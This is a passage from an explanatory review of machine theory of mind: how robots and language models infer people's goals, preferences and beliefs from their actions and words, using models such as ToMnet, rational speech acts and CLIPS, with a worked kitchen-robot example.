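But such a network would be hard to train, because someone would have to label each move it learned from with the goal behind it. An agent always has access to its own goal, even when it fails. If the kitchen robot drops the mug on its way to the kettle, it still has an example of how an agent moves when its goal is to reach the kettle. This seems to be the best argument for a self-model, and it would hold even if a separate network could do equally well with the same information.

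### Learning about others only by watching

*Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) instead trains a network, ToMnet, that predicts what other agents will do without ever acting itself. It learns from observations of agents moving around grids. One part of the network summarises an agent's past behaviour, a second summarises what the agent has done in the current episode, and a third uses both summaries to predict its next action or the object it will end up taking. Because ToMnet is trained on many agents, it also learns what agents in general tend to do, which gives it a reasonable first guess about a new one.

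In one experiment, each agent preferred one of four objects, but a fifth of the agents were penalized so heavily for moving that they usually took whatever was nearest. If an agent had gone a long way for an orange object, ToMnet predicted that it would do so again. If an agent had taken a green object that happened to be close, ToMnet mostly predicted that it would take a nearby object next time. Inverse planning gives the same result, since a short trip is weak evidence of a preference, but ToMnet learned this without using its formula.

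In a harder experiment, Rabinowitz and colleagues trained ToMnet on 120 neural-network agents and tested it on 120 new ones. Some agents were blind, some could see the squares around them but had no memory, and some had both sight and memory. ToMnet identified each new agent's kind from a few past episodes. It predicted that a blind agent would continue until it hit a wall and then turn. It also divided the agents without memory into those that followed walls clockwise and those that followed them anticlockwise, a difference the researchers had not noticed. A sighted agent that used its own policy to interpret a blind one might not find any goal that explained the blind agent's route.

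This flexibility takes a lot of training data, which *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023) lists as one of ToMnet's limitations. ToMnet also doesn't have to name a goal, since its summaries of agents are lists of numbers that help it predict. In the simplest tasks, agents with the same favourite object had visibly similar summaries. In the harder experiment, Rabinowitz and colleagues could make little sense of the summaries until they limited how much information these could carry. A kitchen robot with such a network might predict that the woman will walk to the kettle but be unable to tell her what it thinks she wants.

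Much of the later research also uses separate models. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) notes that recent methods mostly train a dedicated module to represent other agents, and contrasts them with Raileanu and colleagues' reuse of the agent's own policy. *ToMCAT* (2025) extends ToMnet to teams, using one model to predict several types of agent from the viewpoint of several types of observer. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises some earlier methods for fixing in advance how they represent an intention. Self Other-Modeling has the same problem, because it can only choose from a list of goals. Few studies directly compare self-models with separately learned ones.

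*When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?* (2026) trains a separate network to predict where an opponent intends to go, using the opponent's actual outcome as the label for its earlier moves. This is hindsight relabelling applied to someone else's behaviour. The kitchen robot could watch the woman until she reached the kettle, then store her earlier steps as examples of going to the kettle. The method works well when people get what they want, but if she trips and breaks the mug, the robot will wrongly record breaking it as her goal.

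The two approaches can be combined. *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) proposes that an agent should simulate others with its own thinking when it has no evidence about them, then improve its model of them through observation and interaction. That seems sensible for a household robot, which will meet unfamiliar visitors but also live with the same people for years.

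### Matching a person's movements to the robot's own

In these grid worlds, every agent has the same few moves, and the observer can see which one another agent has made. A robot watching a person has to infer the person's actions from video. In their survey of the field, *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, Albrecht and Stone (2017) assume that the observer can somehow identify actions, and they treat recognizing actions from raw sensor data as a separate research area. Bennett and Maruyama also left this problem open.

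One solution is to compare predictions with what happens. In MOSAIC, a theory of motor control that Daniel Wolpert and Mitsuo Kawato proposed in 1998, the brain has many pairs of models. In each pair, one model produces movements and the other predicts their results, and the pairs that predict best get the most control. Yiannis Demiris's HAMMER architecture applied a similar idea to robots that watch others. Without moving, the robot runs all its own controllers as though it were in the demonstrator's position. It then identifies the demonstrator's action as the one whose predicted result is closest to what it sees next.

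*Beyond the Self* (Saponaro, Jamone and colleagues, 2019) used results differently. Its robot had learned in an earlier study by grasping, tapping and touching balls and boxes on a table. It recorded each object's size, shape and colour and what happened to it, such as how fast it moved. Two people described these events aloud, so the robot also learned which of 49 words went with which events.

The robot then watched a person do similar things. If the person does something unfamiliar to a ball and the ball shoots away, the robot can infer that the action was probably a tap, because its own taps have had that effect. It never has to compare a human arm with its own. Once it has identified some actions in this way, it can learn what the person's hand does during a tap and recognise later taps from the hand alone. Saponaro and colleagues combine the two kinds of evidence by multiplying them:

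*P*(*a* | scene, hand) ∝ *P*<sub>own</sub>(*a* | scene) × *P*<sub>hand</sub>(*a* | hand),

where the first factor comes from the robot's own experience with objects and the second from the path of the person's hand.

Saponaro and colleagues simulate a case where the evidence from the effect conflicts with the evidence from the hand. A person tries to tap a small ball, but it hardly moves. In the robot's experience, a ball usually moves this little after a touch, so the evidence from the effect favours "touch". The combined estimate favours "tap" only if the hand evidence gives "tap" a probability above 0.81. An observer that relies on effects will therefore tend to misread people when they fail, which is often when they could use help.

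The robot could also describe events in sentences, using a grammar that the researchers had written. When it had evidence of a grasp, it joined the action and the result with "and" if the object moved, or "but" if the object stayed still. It could therefore use words it had learned from descriptions of its own behaviour to describe someone else's, although it still called the person "the robot", "he" or "Baltazar", which was its own name.

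These were individual examples, so they don't show how often the robot was right. The robot knew only three actions, and it recognised what people did to an object without inferring why. The method also assumes that an action has the same effect whoever performs it.

The robot could infer the goal by putting the recognised action, and its uncertainty about that action, into the inverse-planning formula. Suppose the camera evidence favours a step left over a step right by 9 to 1. The likelihood for the kettle is then 0.9 × 0.88 + 0.1 × 0.12. With equal priors, the probability that the kettle is the goal is 0.80, compared with 0.88 when the robot was certain of the step.

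### Telling an agent from a random walker

So far, the observer has always known which things were agents. In a real kitchen, it would have to distinguish agents, such as a cat, from other things that move, such as steam and swinging doors. *Artificial Empathy* (Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan, 2026) proposes that a system could identify agents by checking which parts of a scene it can predict with a modified version of its own decision-making.

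They begin with an agent that has learned a game. It has an encoder, which turns what it sees into an internal state, a transition model, which predicts the state that each action would lead to, and a network that scores how good each state is. The observing system starts with copies of all three. It sees only a stream of images, with no record of anyone's actions. To predict the next state, it supposes that some agent *A* is choosing actions, and averages over the actions that agent might take:

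*p*\*(*s*<sub>*t*+1</sub> | *s*<sub>*t*</sub>, *A*) = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *P*(*a*<sub>*i*</sub>) *q*(*s*<sub>*t*+1</sub> | *s*<sub>*t*</sub>, *a*<sub>*i*</sub>).

Here *q* is the transition model, and *P*(*a*<sub>*i*</sub>) is higher for actions that lead to states with better scores. The system then adjusts its networks to reduce the loss

*L* = *D*<sub>KL</sub> + 10*H* + 100*R*<sub>*p*</sub> + 1000*R*<sub>*q*</sub> + 1000*R*<sub>*Q*</sub>.

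*D*<sub>KL</sub> measures how far the predicted next state is from the one the system encodes from the next image. *H* is the entropy of the action probabilities, which is high when they are spread evenly, so this term pushes the system to commit to a particular action. The *R* terms measure how far the encoder, the transition model and the scoring network have moved from their starting weights. The system can therefore attribute new preferences to the agent it is watching, but the *R* terms penalize any change from those weights.

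Kuhn and colleagues tested this on a 15 by 15 grid. The original agent had learned to collect three pieces of food. The system then watched an expert play a different game, whose aim was to reach the lower-left edge, while a decoy wandered the same grid at random. After this training, the system had to play the edge game itself, using the scores it had inferred. Over five runs, it did far better than a random walk after 35 episodes and came close to the expert. Kuhn and colleagues conclude that it had implicitly distinguished the expert from the decoy, since copying the decoy would have scored poorly.

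They say the experiment shows that the method is feasible, but not that it is robust or works at scale. The grid was small and fully visible, with one real agent and one decoy. They chose the original agent by hand, and its structure was similar to the expert's. They have not tested how performance falls as the two become less alike, or what happens with several real agents or with agents that change their behaviour. They also have not systematically examined how much the results depend on the weights in the loss.

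The experiment also lacks a comparison with a system that starts from random weights and has no penalty for moving away from them. Without it, we can't tell how much the original agent's experience contributed. A network might learn to imitate the expert simply because the expert is easier to predict than the decoy. The decoy, a random walker, is also unusually easy to rule out. Water in a sink would be a harder case, because it runs to the drain by a short route every time, and a system that looks for goals might well infer that the drain is the water's goal. Kuhn and colleagues raise this problem with the example of an apple falling off a table, but their grid contained nothing that moved as if toward a goal without being an agent.

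## Working out what a speaker wants beyond the words

People speak to get what they want, so a robot can interpret the woman's sentence much as it interprets her step towards the kettle. For each thing she might want, it estimates how likely she would have been to choose those words. If it bases that estimate on what it would have said in her place, it is again using a self-model, this time of how it talks.

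Bennett and Maruyama's robot would stop once it had found every meaning that made "the blue one" appropriate, so it would have no reason to prefer the blue mug to the blue bowl. It could choose better by considering what else the speaker might have said.

### "Bring me the blue one"

Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, proposed a way to calculate this, now known as the rational speech act model. Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, describe its three layers. The lowest is a literal listener, who considers only whether a phrase *u* is true of an object *o*:

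*L*<sub>0</sub>(*o* | *u*) ∝ *P*(*o*) ⟦*u*⟧(*o*).

Here *P*(*o*) is the prior probability that the speaker wants *o*, and ⟦*u*⟧(*o*) is 1 if the phrase is true of the object and 0 if it isn't. The next layer is a speaker, who prefers phrases that would lead the literal listener to the right object without much effort:

*S*<sub>1</sub>(*u* | *o*) ∝ exp(α[log *L*<sub>0</sub>(*o* | *u*) − *C*(*u*)]).

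*C*(*u*) is the effort of saying the phrase, and α is large for a speaker who nearly always picks the best one. This speaker behaves roughly as Grice thought cooperative people do. The top layer is a pragmatic listener, who works backwards from the phrase to what the speaker wanted:

*L*<sub>1</sub>(*o* | *u*) ∝ *P*(*o*) *S*<sub>1</sub>(*u* | *o*).

This is the inverse-planning formula with a phrase in place of an action.

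Suppose the counter holds a blue mug, a blue bowl and a green mug, and the woman can say "blue one", "green one", "mug" or "bowl". All four phrases take the same effort, she is equally likely to want each object, and α is 1. Her probability of using a phrase is then proportional to the chance that a literal listener who hears it would pick the object she wants.

| What she wants | "blue one" | "green one" | "mug" | "bowl" |
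|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue mug | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Blue bowl | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Green mug | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

A speaker says "bring me the blue one", which could mean the blue mug or the blue bowl. A literal listener considers the two equally likely. But if the speaker wanted the bowl, she would say "blue one" only a third of the time, because she could say "bowl", which is certain to work. If she wanted the blue mug, she would say "blue one" half the time, because no phrase is certain to get it. A pragmatic listener therefore gives the mug a probability of (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/3) = 0.6 and the bowl 0.4.

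This preference is weak, and it changes with the assumptions. With α at 4, the probability of the mug rises to 0.89. If she has just taken out a box of cereal, making the prior odds 7 to 3 in favour of the bowl, the probability of the mug falls to 0.39, and the robot should bring the bowl.

The mug's probability also depends on what else she could have said, such as "blue mug" or "blue bowl". If those phrases take no more effort to say than the others, the probability is only 0.56, because she could have asked for either object unambiguously. Scontras and colleagues note that researchers have no settled method for deciding which alternatives to include. An engineer building a household robot would have to decide which other phrases a person might plausibly have considered.

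### What people do with such phrases

In Frank and Goodman's experiment, people looked at three objects that differed in two ways, such as colour and shape. One group of 206 bet on which word a speaker would use for a particular object. Another group of 263 bet on which object a speaker meant by a particular word. A third group bet on the object after hearing that the speaker had used an unfamiliar word, and Frank and Goodman used these bets to estimate the prior. The model's predictions correlated almost perfectly with the average bets of the first group (*r* = 0.98) and the second group (*r* = 0.99).

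In *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games*, Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues (2021) argue that the result for listeners shows much less than it seems to. In most of the trials, the word either identified one object on its own or left an ambiguity that reasoning could not resolve. Only about 17% of trials were like the one in the kitchen, where thinking about the speaker favours one object. In three new experiments, they compared the full model with a literal listener who used only the word's meaning and the prior, and overall the full model did no better. They found signs of reasoning about the speaker in only 2 of 24 conditions.

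In the last experiment, the researchers tried to make participants care about the answer by telling them they were helping a bomb squad disarm a bomb. Some participants saw a blue boot, a blue mitt and a green boot, which match the blue mug, blue bowl and green mug in the kitchen example. When the word was "blue", 61% chose the blue boot, close to the 0.6 in that example. When the word was "boot", the model again gives the blue boot the higher probability, since someone who wanted the green one could have said "green". But 64% of participants chose the green boot. Neither the model nor the literal listener explains why people would reason about the speaker when they hear a colour but not a shape.

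However, the robot needs to know how people choose their words, not to listen as people do. Sikos and colleagues accept that participants who played the speaker chose informative words, and the robot could use this even if human listeners rarely do. The main weakness of the evidence about speakers is that the game is so restrictive. Frank and Goodman, for example, asked participants whether they would say "blue" or "circle", whereas people in a kitchen aren't limited to two words.

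### Combining words with actions

The woman usually moves as well as speaks, and the robot can use both kinds of evidence at once. If her plan for reaching goal *g* is π<sub>*g*</sub>, and her words and movements both follow from that plan, then

*P*(*g* | *u*, *a*<sub>1</sub>, …, *a*<sub>*t*</sub>) ∝ *P*(*g*) *P*(*u* | π<sub>*g*</sub>) *P*(*a*<sub>1</sub> | π<sub>*g*</sub>) … *P*(*a*<sub>*t*</sub> | π<sub>*g*</sub>).

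Suppose she wants either the blue mug, to fill at the kettle, or the blue bowl, to wash at the sink. From the words "blue one" alone, the probability that she wants the mug is 0.6. In the earlier example, one step left gave the kettle a probability of 0.88. If she says "blue one" and steps left, the probability that she wants the mug is 0.92.

*Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people combine the evidence in this way. In its mazes, a human character and a robot work together to reach one of four coloured gems. Some gems are behind locked doors, and each door needs a key of the same colour. The human starts by giving the robot an instruction, such as "Can you unlock the blue door for me?"

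In the maze where she says this, she can already reach the green gem alone, so she wouldn't need help if she wanted that. If she wanted the red gem, she would have asked for the red door that is closer to it. That leaves the yellow and blue gems, though she mentioned neither. The model infers this by working out the team's best plan for each gem and picking out the actions worth mentioning, such as opening a door. The language model GPT-3 then estimates how likely a person would be to describe those actions in her words.

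Ying and colleagues showed 20 such episodes to 120 people, half of whom saw the instructions. Before anyone in the maze had moved, those who saw them gave the true goal an average probability of 0.51, and those who didn't gave it 0.23. The model gave it 0.64 with the instructions and 0.25 without them. By the end, the movements had made the goal clear, and all four probabilities were above 0.9. The model's estimates correlated with people's at 0.965 when both had the instructions and at 0.87 when only the people did.

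### A robot that has to help

The model of Ying and colleagues watches the team from outside. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, put a similar model inside the robot, in a system called CLIPS. It works as follows:

1. For each possible goal, the robot's planner computes a joint plan, which covers what the person and the robot should each do.
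2. The robot simulates the plan, picks out the actions worth mentioning, and forms commands from a few of them at a time.
3. A language model estimates how likely a person would be to put each command into the words that the robot heard.
4. The robot combines this with how well the plan explains the person's movements, and updates the probability of each goal.
5. It takes the action with the lowest expected cost, averaged over the goals by their probability.

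CLIPS first uses the robot's own planner to model the speaker's. It assumes that the person planned for both of them just as the robot would have, then spoke and moved according to that plan. The robot also uses the planner's cost estimates to decide how to help. Its knowledge of how people phrase things, however, comes from other people. The language model learned from their writing, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues decided which actions were worth mentioning.

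The robot must not treat its own behaviour as evidence about the person. If it has stood still so far, and the joint plan for some goal has it standing still, the formula would count this in favour of that goal. The robot would then infer from its own inaction that the person doesn't need help. CLIPS avoids this by updating only on what the person does.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 problems in the mazes and 25 in VirtualHome, a simulated household. In one maze, the person asks for a red key but needs two to reach the red gem, and CLIPS fetches both. In one household problem, she puts three plates on the table and says, "Could you get the forks and knives?" The robot has to work out that she wants three of each. The researchers compared CLIPS with versions of it that used only the words or only the movements, and with a literal listener that ignored the person's goals and movements.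 In the mazes, they also tested GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. The table shows the average probability each system assigned to the true goal, and what share of the help it chose was right (its precision).

| Method | True goal, mazes | Correct help, mazes | True goal, household | Correct help, household |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.59 |
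| Movements only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| Literal listener | – | 0.65 | – | 0.64 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 | – | – |
| Human participants | 0.67 | 0.83 | – | – |

The literal listener's figure for the mazes comes from the better of two versions. The human figures come from 100 people who each judged 15 of the maze problems. Their average judgements correlated with those of CLIPS at 0.93 for goals and 0.96 for how to help. The other systems' plans were 26% to 68% longer than CLIPS's plans.

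The version that used only words did clearly worse at identifying the goal, which shows that context matters. The results are weaker evidence of how well CLIPS would work with real people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote the problems themselves, though they drew on conversations they had observed in exploratory studies. When they measured how long the plans took, a simulated person did the human's part by following a joint plan of the kind CLIPS assumes. A real person might have planned differently, or not planned for the robot at all.

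### Whether language models need a model of the speaker

GPT-4V gave the true goal a probability of 0.29, barely above the 0.25 expected from guessing among four gems. This is weak evidence that language models can't understand indirect requests, because GPT-4V also had to read a maze from a single image and plan several moves ahead, with no worked examples. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that this spatial reasoning and planning may explain its poor result. A model could understand that "Can you pass me the red key?" is a request for whichever red key is useful, and still be unable to tell which one that is.

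GPT-4V is also an old model, so its score is weak evidence about the systems of 2026. A fair test would give a current model the same 30 problems, once as images and once as written lists of positions. If it did well only with the lists, its trouble would be in reading the maze images. The researchers could then give it the costs of the joint plans that CLIPS computes and check whether it still chose worse help than CLIPS. Only that comparison would show whether the explicit model of the speaker adds anything beyond better planning.

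Some robots may need to learn to use plain instructions before we can learn much from how they handle indirect ones. In Fei and colleagues' tests, some robots ignored their instructions.

An explicit model has practical advantages even if a language model becomes equally accurate. It produces a probability for every goal, which the robot can use to decide whether to act or ask. It also keeps its assumptions separate, so an engineer who finds that the robot misjudges what is worth mentioning can fix that without changing the planner. However, someone has to list the possible goals and commands, and CLIPS goes through all of them. The mazes it was tested on had only four goals, but a kitchen could have thousands, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that going through every possibility becomes impossible when there are too many.

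The two approaches also overlap, because CLIPS already relies on a language model to judge how people phrase things. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues chose old, fairly small models for this because they had not been trained further to follow instructions, and so spread their probabilities over a wider range of phrasings. A model that always gives the single most polished wording might be worse at predicting what a person in a hurry would say.

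### What a request reveals about tomorrow

Words can also reveal what someone will want next time. If the woman asks for the blue mug because it is the only clean one, the robot should bring her a clean mug tomorrow, whatever its colour. Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, studied this with a program that books flights. Suppose a user asks for "the JetBlue flight", which happens to be expensive. Her choice alone could mean that she likes expensive flights, but she mentioned the airline and not the price, which suggests that she cares about the airline.

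Lin and colleagues represent a person's preferences as a list of weights θ on features such as airline, price and number of stops. Their speaker chooses words partly to get the right flight now and partly to describe her preferences:

*P*(*u* | θ) = *w* *P*<sub>action</sub>(*u* | θ) + (1 − *w*) *P*<sub>reward</sub>(*u* | θ).

Only the first part depends on which flights are available. The weight *w* is high for someone who thinks only about the current booking.

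Suppose one mug in the kitchen is both the only blue one and the only clean one, and the woman asks for "the clean one". She generally cares about either cleanliness or blue, and the robot starts with no idea which. "The clean one" and "the blue one" would both get her the same mug, so *P*<sub>action</sub> is 0.5 in either case. But if she were describing her preferences, she would say "clean" with a probability of perhaps 0.9 if she cared about cleanliness and 0.1 if she cared about blue. With *w* at 0.5, her words have a probability of 0.7 in the first case and 0.3 in the second, so the robot gives cleanliness a probability of 0.7. With *w* at 1, it would still bring the right mug but learn nothing about which she cares about.

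To get realistic language, Lin and colleagues paired up online workers for 813 games. One player received a random set of preferences and described the flight that best matched them. The other chose flights in later rounds, and scored more by choosing correctly without asking for another description. Some players described only the flight in front of them, for example by its price, while others tried to list all their preferences. Many descriptions fell in between, such as "one stop that is short". The full model was 12% more accurate, in relative terms, than models that treated language only as a way to pick out a flight.

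The players were following assigned preferences, so they knew exactly what those preferences were and had a reason to reveal them. A person asking for a mug may not know their own preferences so exactly or have a reason to reveal them. The robot should therefore draw weaker conclusions from a single request and combine evidence from requests over many mornings. Lin and colleagues' model combines evidence across rounds by using its conclusions from each round as the prior for the next.

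People can also help by choosing how they talk to an agent. *How to talk so AI will learn* (2022) distinguishes instructions from descriptions and relates the choice between them to the agent's autonomy. The instruction "Bring the blue mug" is easy for a robot to follow but may be no use tomorrow if the blue mug is dirty. The description "I like clean mugs" would still apply then, but it leaves the robot to work out which mug to bring today. Instructions may be enough if the speaker will always be there to direct the robot, but if it has to set the table while she is out, it needs to know what she likes.

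### Speakers who are not efficient

All these models assume that people choose their words fairly efficiently, but people often forget to mention things, repeat themselves and use the first phrase that comes to mind. Ying and colleagues call their own speaker "overly rational" because it always has the best plan in mind and mentions every important action in it. A real speaker might leave one out by accident or describe a worse plan. Lin and colleagues' results may also be better than their model would achieve with typical players, because they tested it on the 91 games with the highest scores, in which the players had communicated best.

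How much harm this does depends on how efficient the robot expects people to be. Suppose the woman always asks for things by colour, out of habit. She would say "blue one" for either the mug or the bowl, so the right probability for the mug is 0.5. With α at 1, the robot's estimate is 0.6, only slightly too high. With α at 4, it is 0.89, and the robot may hand over the mug without checking. A low α is therefore safer to assume for someone the robot has just met.

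People seem to adjust in a similar way. Mayn, Loy and Demberg, in *Beliefs About the Speaker's Reasoning Ability Influence Pragmatic Interpretation*, asked participants to interpret ambiguous messages in a game like Frank and Goodman's. Those who thought the speaker was a child were more likely to take a message literally than those who thought the speaker was an adult. A robot could adjust too, by allowing for two kinds of speaker. Suppose there is an even chance that the person asking for "the blue one" picks any true phrase at random. Someone who wanted the bowl would then say "blue one" with probability 5/12 instead of 1/3, and the mug's probability would fall from 0.6 to 0.55.

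Silence can mislead the robot more than a careless phrase. In Ying and colleagues' model, a person whose plan includes something useful for the robot to do mentions it with a probability of 0.95, and a person who needs nothing stays silent with the same probability. If both cases were equally likely beforehand and the woman says nothing, the robot will be 95% sure that she doesn't need help. But if she dislikes asking and would stay silent half the time when she needed help, the robot should be only 66% sure.

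## Correcting for the ways the other person differs

A robot that interprets people's actions by assuming they follow its own policy will be confidently wrong about anyone who doesn't choose as it does. Suppose the woman in the kitchen uses a wheelchair, and the gap to the right of the table is too narrow for it. She can get to the sink only by going left and around the far side. She therefore sets off to the left nine times in ten, whether she wants the kettle or the sink.

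She steps left with probability 0.9 whether she wants the kettle or the sink, so a left step is not evidence for either, and the robot should keep the probability of the kettle at 0.5. But the robot would have gone right to reach the sink, so it treats her left steps as evidence for the kettle and raises the probability to 0.88 after one step and 0.98 after two. If she wants each equally often, the robot will be right only half the time when it is 98% sure.

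The robot can hedge by allowing that she may be different. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.8 to her choosing as it does and 0.2 to her having this constraint. She then steps left with probability 0.8 × 0.88 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.88 if she wants the kettle, and 0.8 × 0.12 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.28 if she wants the sink. After seeing one step left, the robot therefore gives a probability of 0.76 to her wanting the kettle. For two steps, it squares the 0.88, 0.12 and 0.9 before weighting and adding them, because she either has the constraint for both steps or for neither.

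| Steps left | Right answer | Self-model | Hedged self-model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.50 | over 0.99 | 0.82 |

The hedge stops the robot from becoming certain, but it doesn't reveal what kind of person she is. After two steps, the probability that she has the constraint has risen only from 0.2 to 0.34, because a person who was like the robot and wanted the kettle would have moved in much the same way.

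### What an action costs her

The self-model goes wrong here because the robot uses the effort it would need to reach the sink instead of the effort she would need. If the robot can measure the chair and the gap, it can predict her route correctly by running its planner with a wider body. The robot can't see some other difficulties. Someone with a sore wrist may heat water in a small pan because the kettle is heavy, and a robot that lifts kettles easily may conclude that they want to boil an egg.

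The robot can learn about such constraints by watching her when it already knows her goal. Suppose she says she is going to wash a bowl and then sets off to the left. Someone like the robot would do that with probability 0.12, and someone with the constraint with probability 0.9, so the probability that she has the constraint rises from 0.2 to 0.65. A second such occasion raises it to 0.93. When she next steps left without saying anything, the robot will give a probability of 0.51 that she is going to the kettle, which is almost exactly right. It would have learned much less from trips where she didn't state her goal, because a person who always goes left may just want the kettle often.

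Before the robot can compare its effort with hers, it has to know which of its actions correspond to hers. Researchers who study imitation call this the correspondence problem. A two-fingered gripper can't copy the joint angles of a hand, but the robot can match actions by their results, as Saponaro and colleagues' robot did. This fails when the robot could not have produced the result. If she carries four mugs hooked on her fingers, which the robot has never done, its policy may give that action a probability of zero under every goal, and Bayes' rule then can't give a probability for any goal. Raileanu and colleagues left partners with different actions or rewards to future work.

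Language models also misjudge how hard mental work is for people. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, asked more than 20 models how hard exam questions would be for students, and compared their estimates with real students' results. The average rank correlation was only 0.28, and GPT-5's was 0.34. Advanced models tended to overestimate the students. For 70.4% of the medical licensing questions that people found hardest, over 90% of the models answered correctly. Telling a model to answer as a weak student typically changed its accuracy by less than 1%.

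Li and colleagues also used the models' own wrong answers to measure difficulty, which is close to what a self-model does. They report that this measure matched the students even less well than the models' explicit judgements did. But its correlations across the four exams also average 0.28, so the two measures were about equally poor. The study used only instructions and did not show the models real students' mistakes or train them on student records, which would be the equivalent of learning the woman's costs from her behaviour.

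### What she has seen

Suppose the kettle is on the left and a toaster on the right, and the robot swaps them while the woman is out of the room. She comes back and steps left. Based on where things are now, the robot gives toast a probability of 0.88. But if she doesn't know about the swap, she is heading for where she last saw the kettle, and the robot should give tea the probability of 0.88 instead.

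To avoid this mistake, the robot can keep a separate record *b* of what she believes about the kitchen, and run its policy on that instead of on the real situation:

*P*(*g*, *b* | *a*) ∝ *P*(*g*) *P*(*b*) π(*a* | *b*, *g*).

If the robot thinks there is a 0.2 chance that she saw the swap, then after she takes one step left, the probability that she is making tea is 0.73. If she then says she is making tea, the probability that she missed the swap rises from 0.8 to 0.97, and the robot can tell her where the kettle is.

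In 2017, the psychologist Chris Baker and others published a model that infers goals and beliefs together in this way. Representing the other person's beliefs separately also helps when that person knows more than the observer. In *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) built on Baker's framework for a game in which players need an amulet but don't know which wizard has it. They can search, or pay a little to watch another player who does know. If that player walks past one wizard towards another, the watcher learns something about both. The predictions of a model that reasoned this way and weighed the cost of watching correlated at 0.83 with how long people chose to watch. But the other player was never mistaken, so the result doesn't show how well people allow for someone who knows less than they do.

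The robot fills in her record by working out what she can see. It can estimate where her head is and which way she is facing, place an imaginary camera there in its own 3D map, and redraw the scene. A mug behind the cereal box disappears from this view, and "the mug on the left" may refer to a different mug. Robots did a version of this in the 2000s. *Perspective alignment in spatial language* describes two Sony robot dogs that watched a ball move and could each describe the movement from the other's position. The redrawn view covers only what she can see now, so the robot has to leave the rest of her record as it was when she last looked.

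Calculating what the other person sees is safer than asking a vision-language model to infer it. *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 103 such models could work out how a string of characters would look to someone viewing it from the opposite side. The vast majority did worse than chance, and about three-quarters of the errors reproduced the camera's view. The models did well on separate theory-of-mind questions and better than chance at rotating shapes, but failed when they had to do both at once.

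### Egocentric errors in people

People make egocentric errors too. In a task that Boaz Keysar and colleagues introduced in 2000, a director asks someone to move objects, some of which the director cannot see. In the kitchen, there might be three mugs on a shelf, with a board hiding the smallest from the woman. When she asks for "the small mug", she means the smaller of the two she can see, but a listener going by his own view reaches for the one behind the board. *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (2026) adapts the task for AI models and tests separately whether a model can say what the director sees and whether it uses that knowledge when choosing.

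Nicholas Epley, Keysar and others proposed in 2004 that people start from their own view and adjust it until the answer seems plausible, so they usually stop too early. In their experiments, people were more egocentric under time pressure and less so when they had an incentive to be accurate. Like these people, the hedged robot starts from itself and moves only part of the way.

Speakers can make up for some of this. *The division of labor in communication* (2018) reports that speakers in a director task allowed for objects that might be hidden from them, and that a model of speakers who did this fitted the data far better than a model of purely egocentric speakers. The woman may not allow for hidden objects when she talks to a robot if she assumes it sees what she sees.

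### Pretending not to know

If a language model makes the robot's decisions, an engineer might tell the model that the woman hasn't seen the swap. This may be enough when the model is asked a direct question. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Language Models*, Yongsatianchot (2026) gave GPT-5 a task in which people's own knowledge usually distorts their predictions about someone who lacks it. In every condition, GPT-5 assigned a probability of almost 100% to the answer that fitted the other person's belief.

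Models do worse when they have to act on what somebody else doesn't know. In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) had pairs of models play people with different professions and try to choose the same word from a list of four without communicating. When only one player knew the other's profession, that player should have chosen the word related to it, because the other player couldn't adapt. Most of the 14 models coordinated this way only 20–30% of the time. When neither player knew the other's profession, the sensible choice was the word unrelated to either profession, and most failures came from a player choosing the word related to its own. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded almost every time in the first case, but struggled in the second unless the prompt told it to consider what the other player knew. Most of the other models were much smaller, so their low scores are weak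 evidence about the strongest systems of 2026.

More recent models' knowledge can still affect their answers when nobody asks about that knowledge directly. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, had GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5 models play people who had never heard of an item. They compared the ratings of real items and invented ones with similar names, such as psyllium husk and "Psyllyer humb". When the researchers asked two of the models directly, 96 times each, the simulated people never claimed to know a real item. Yet the simulated people rated real items with a good record 0.32 points higher than the invented ones on a seven-point scale. Among household chemicals, they rated those with a bad record 0.57 points lower than the invented ones. Some of these differences may come from the names, which can hint at whether something is healthy or dangerous. The study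 had no human participants, so it can't show how far people who hadn't heard of the items would do the same.

Withholding information from a model is more reliable than telling the model to ignore it. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) lets a model ask its question to a copy of itself that has never received the information. The kitchen robot can do the same by giving its policy only the woman's record of the room. This works for the swap, which the robot learned about this morning, but it would not remove the knowledge that Lee and colleagues were studying, because the copy has the same training.

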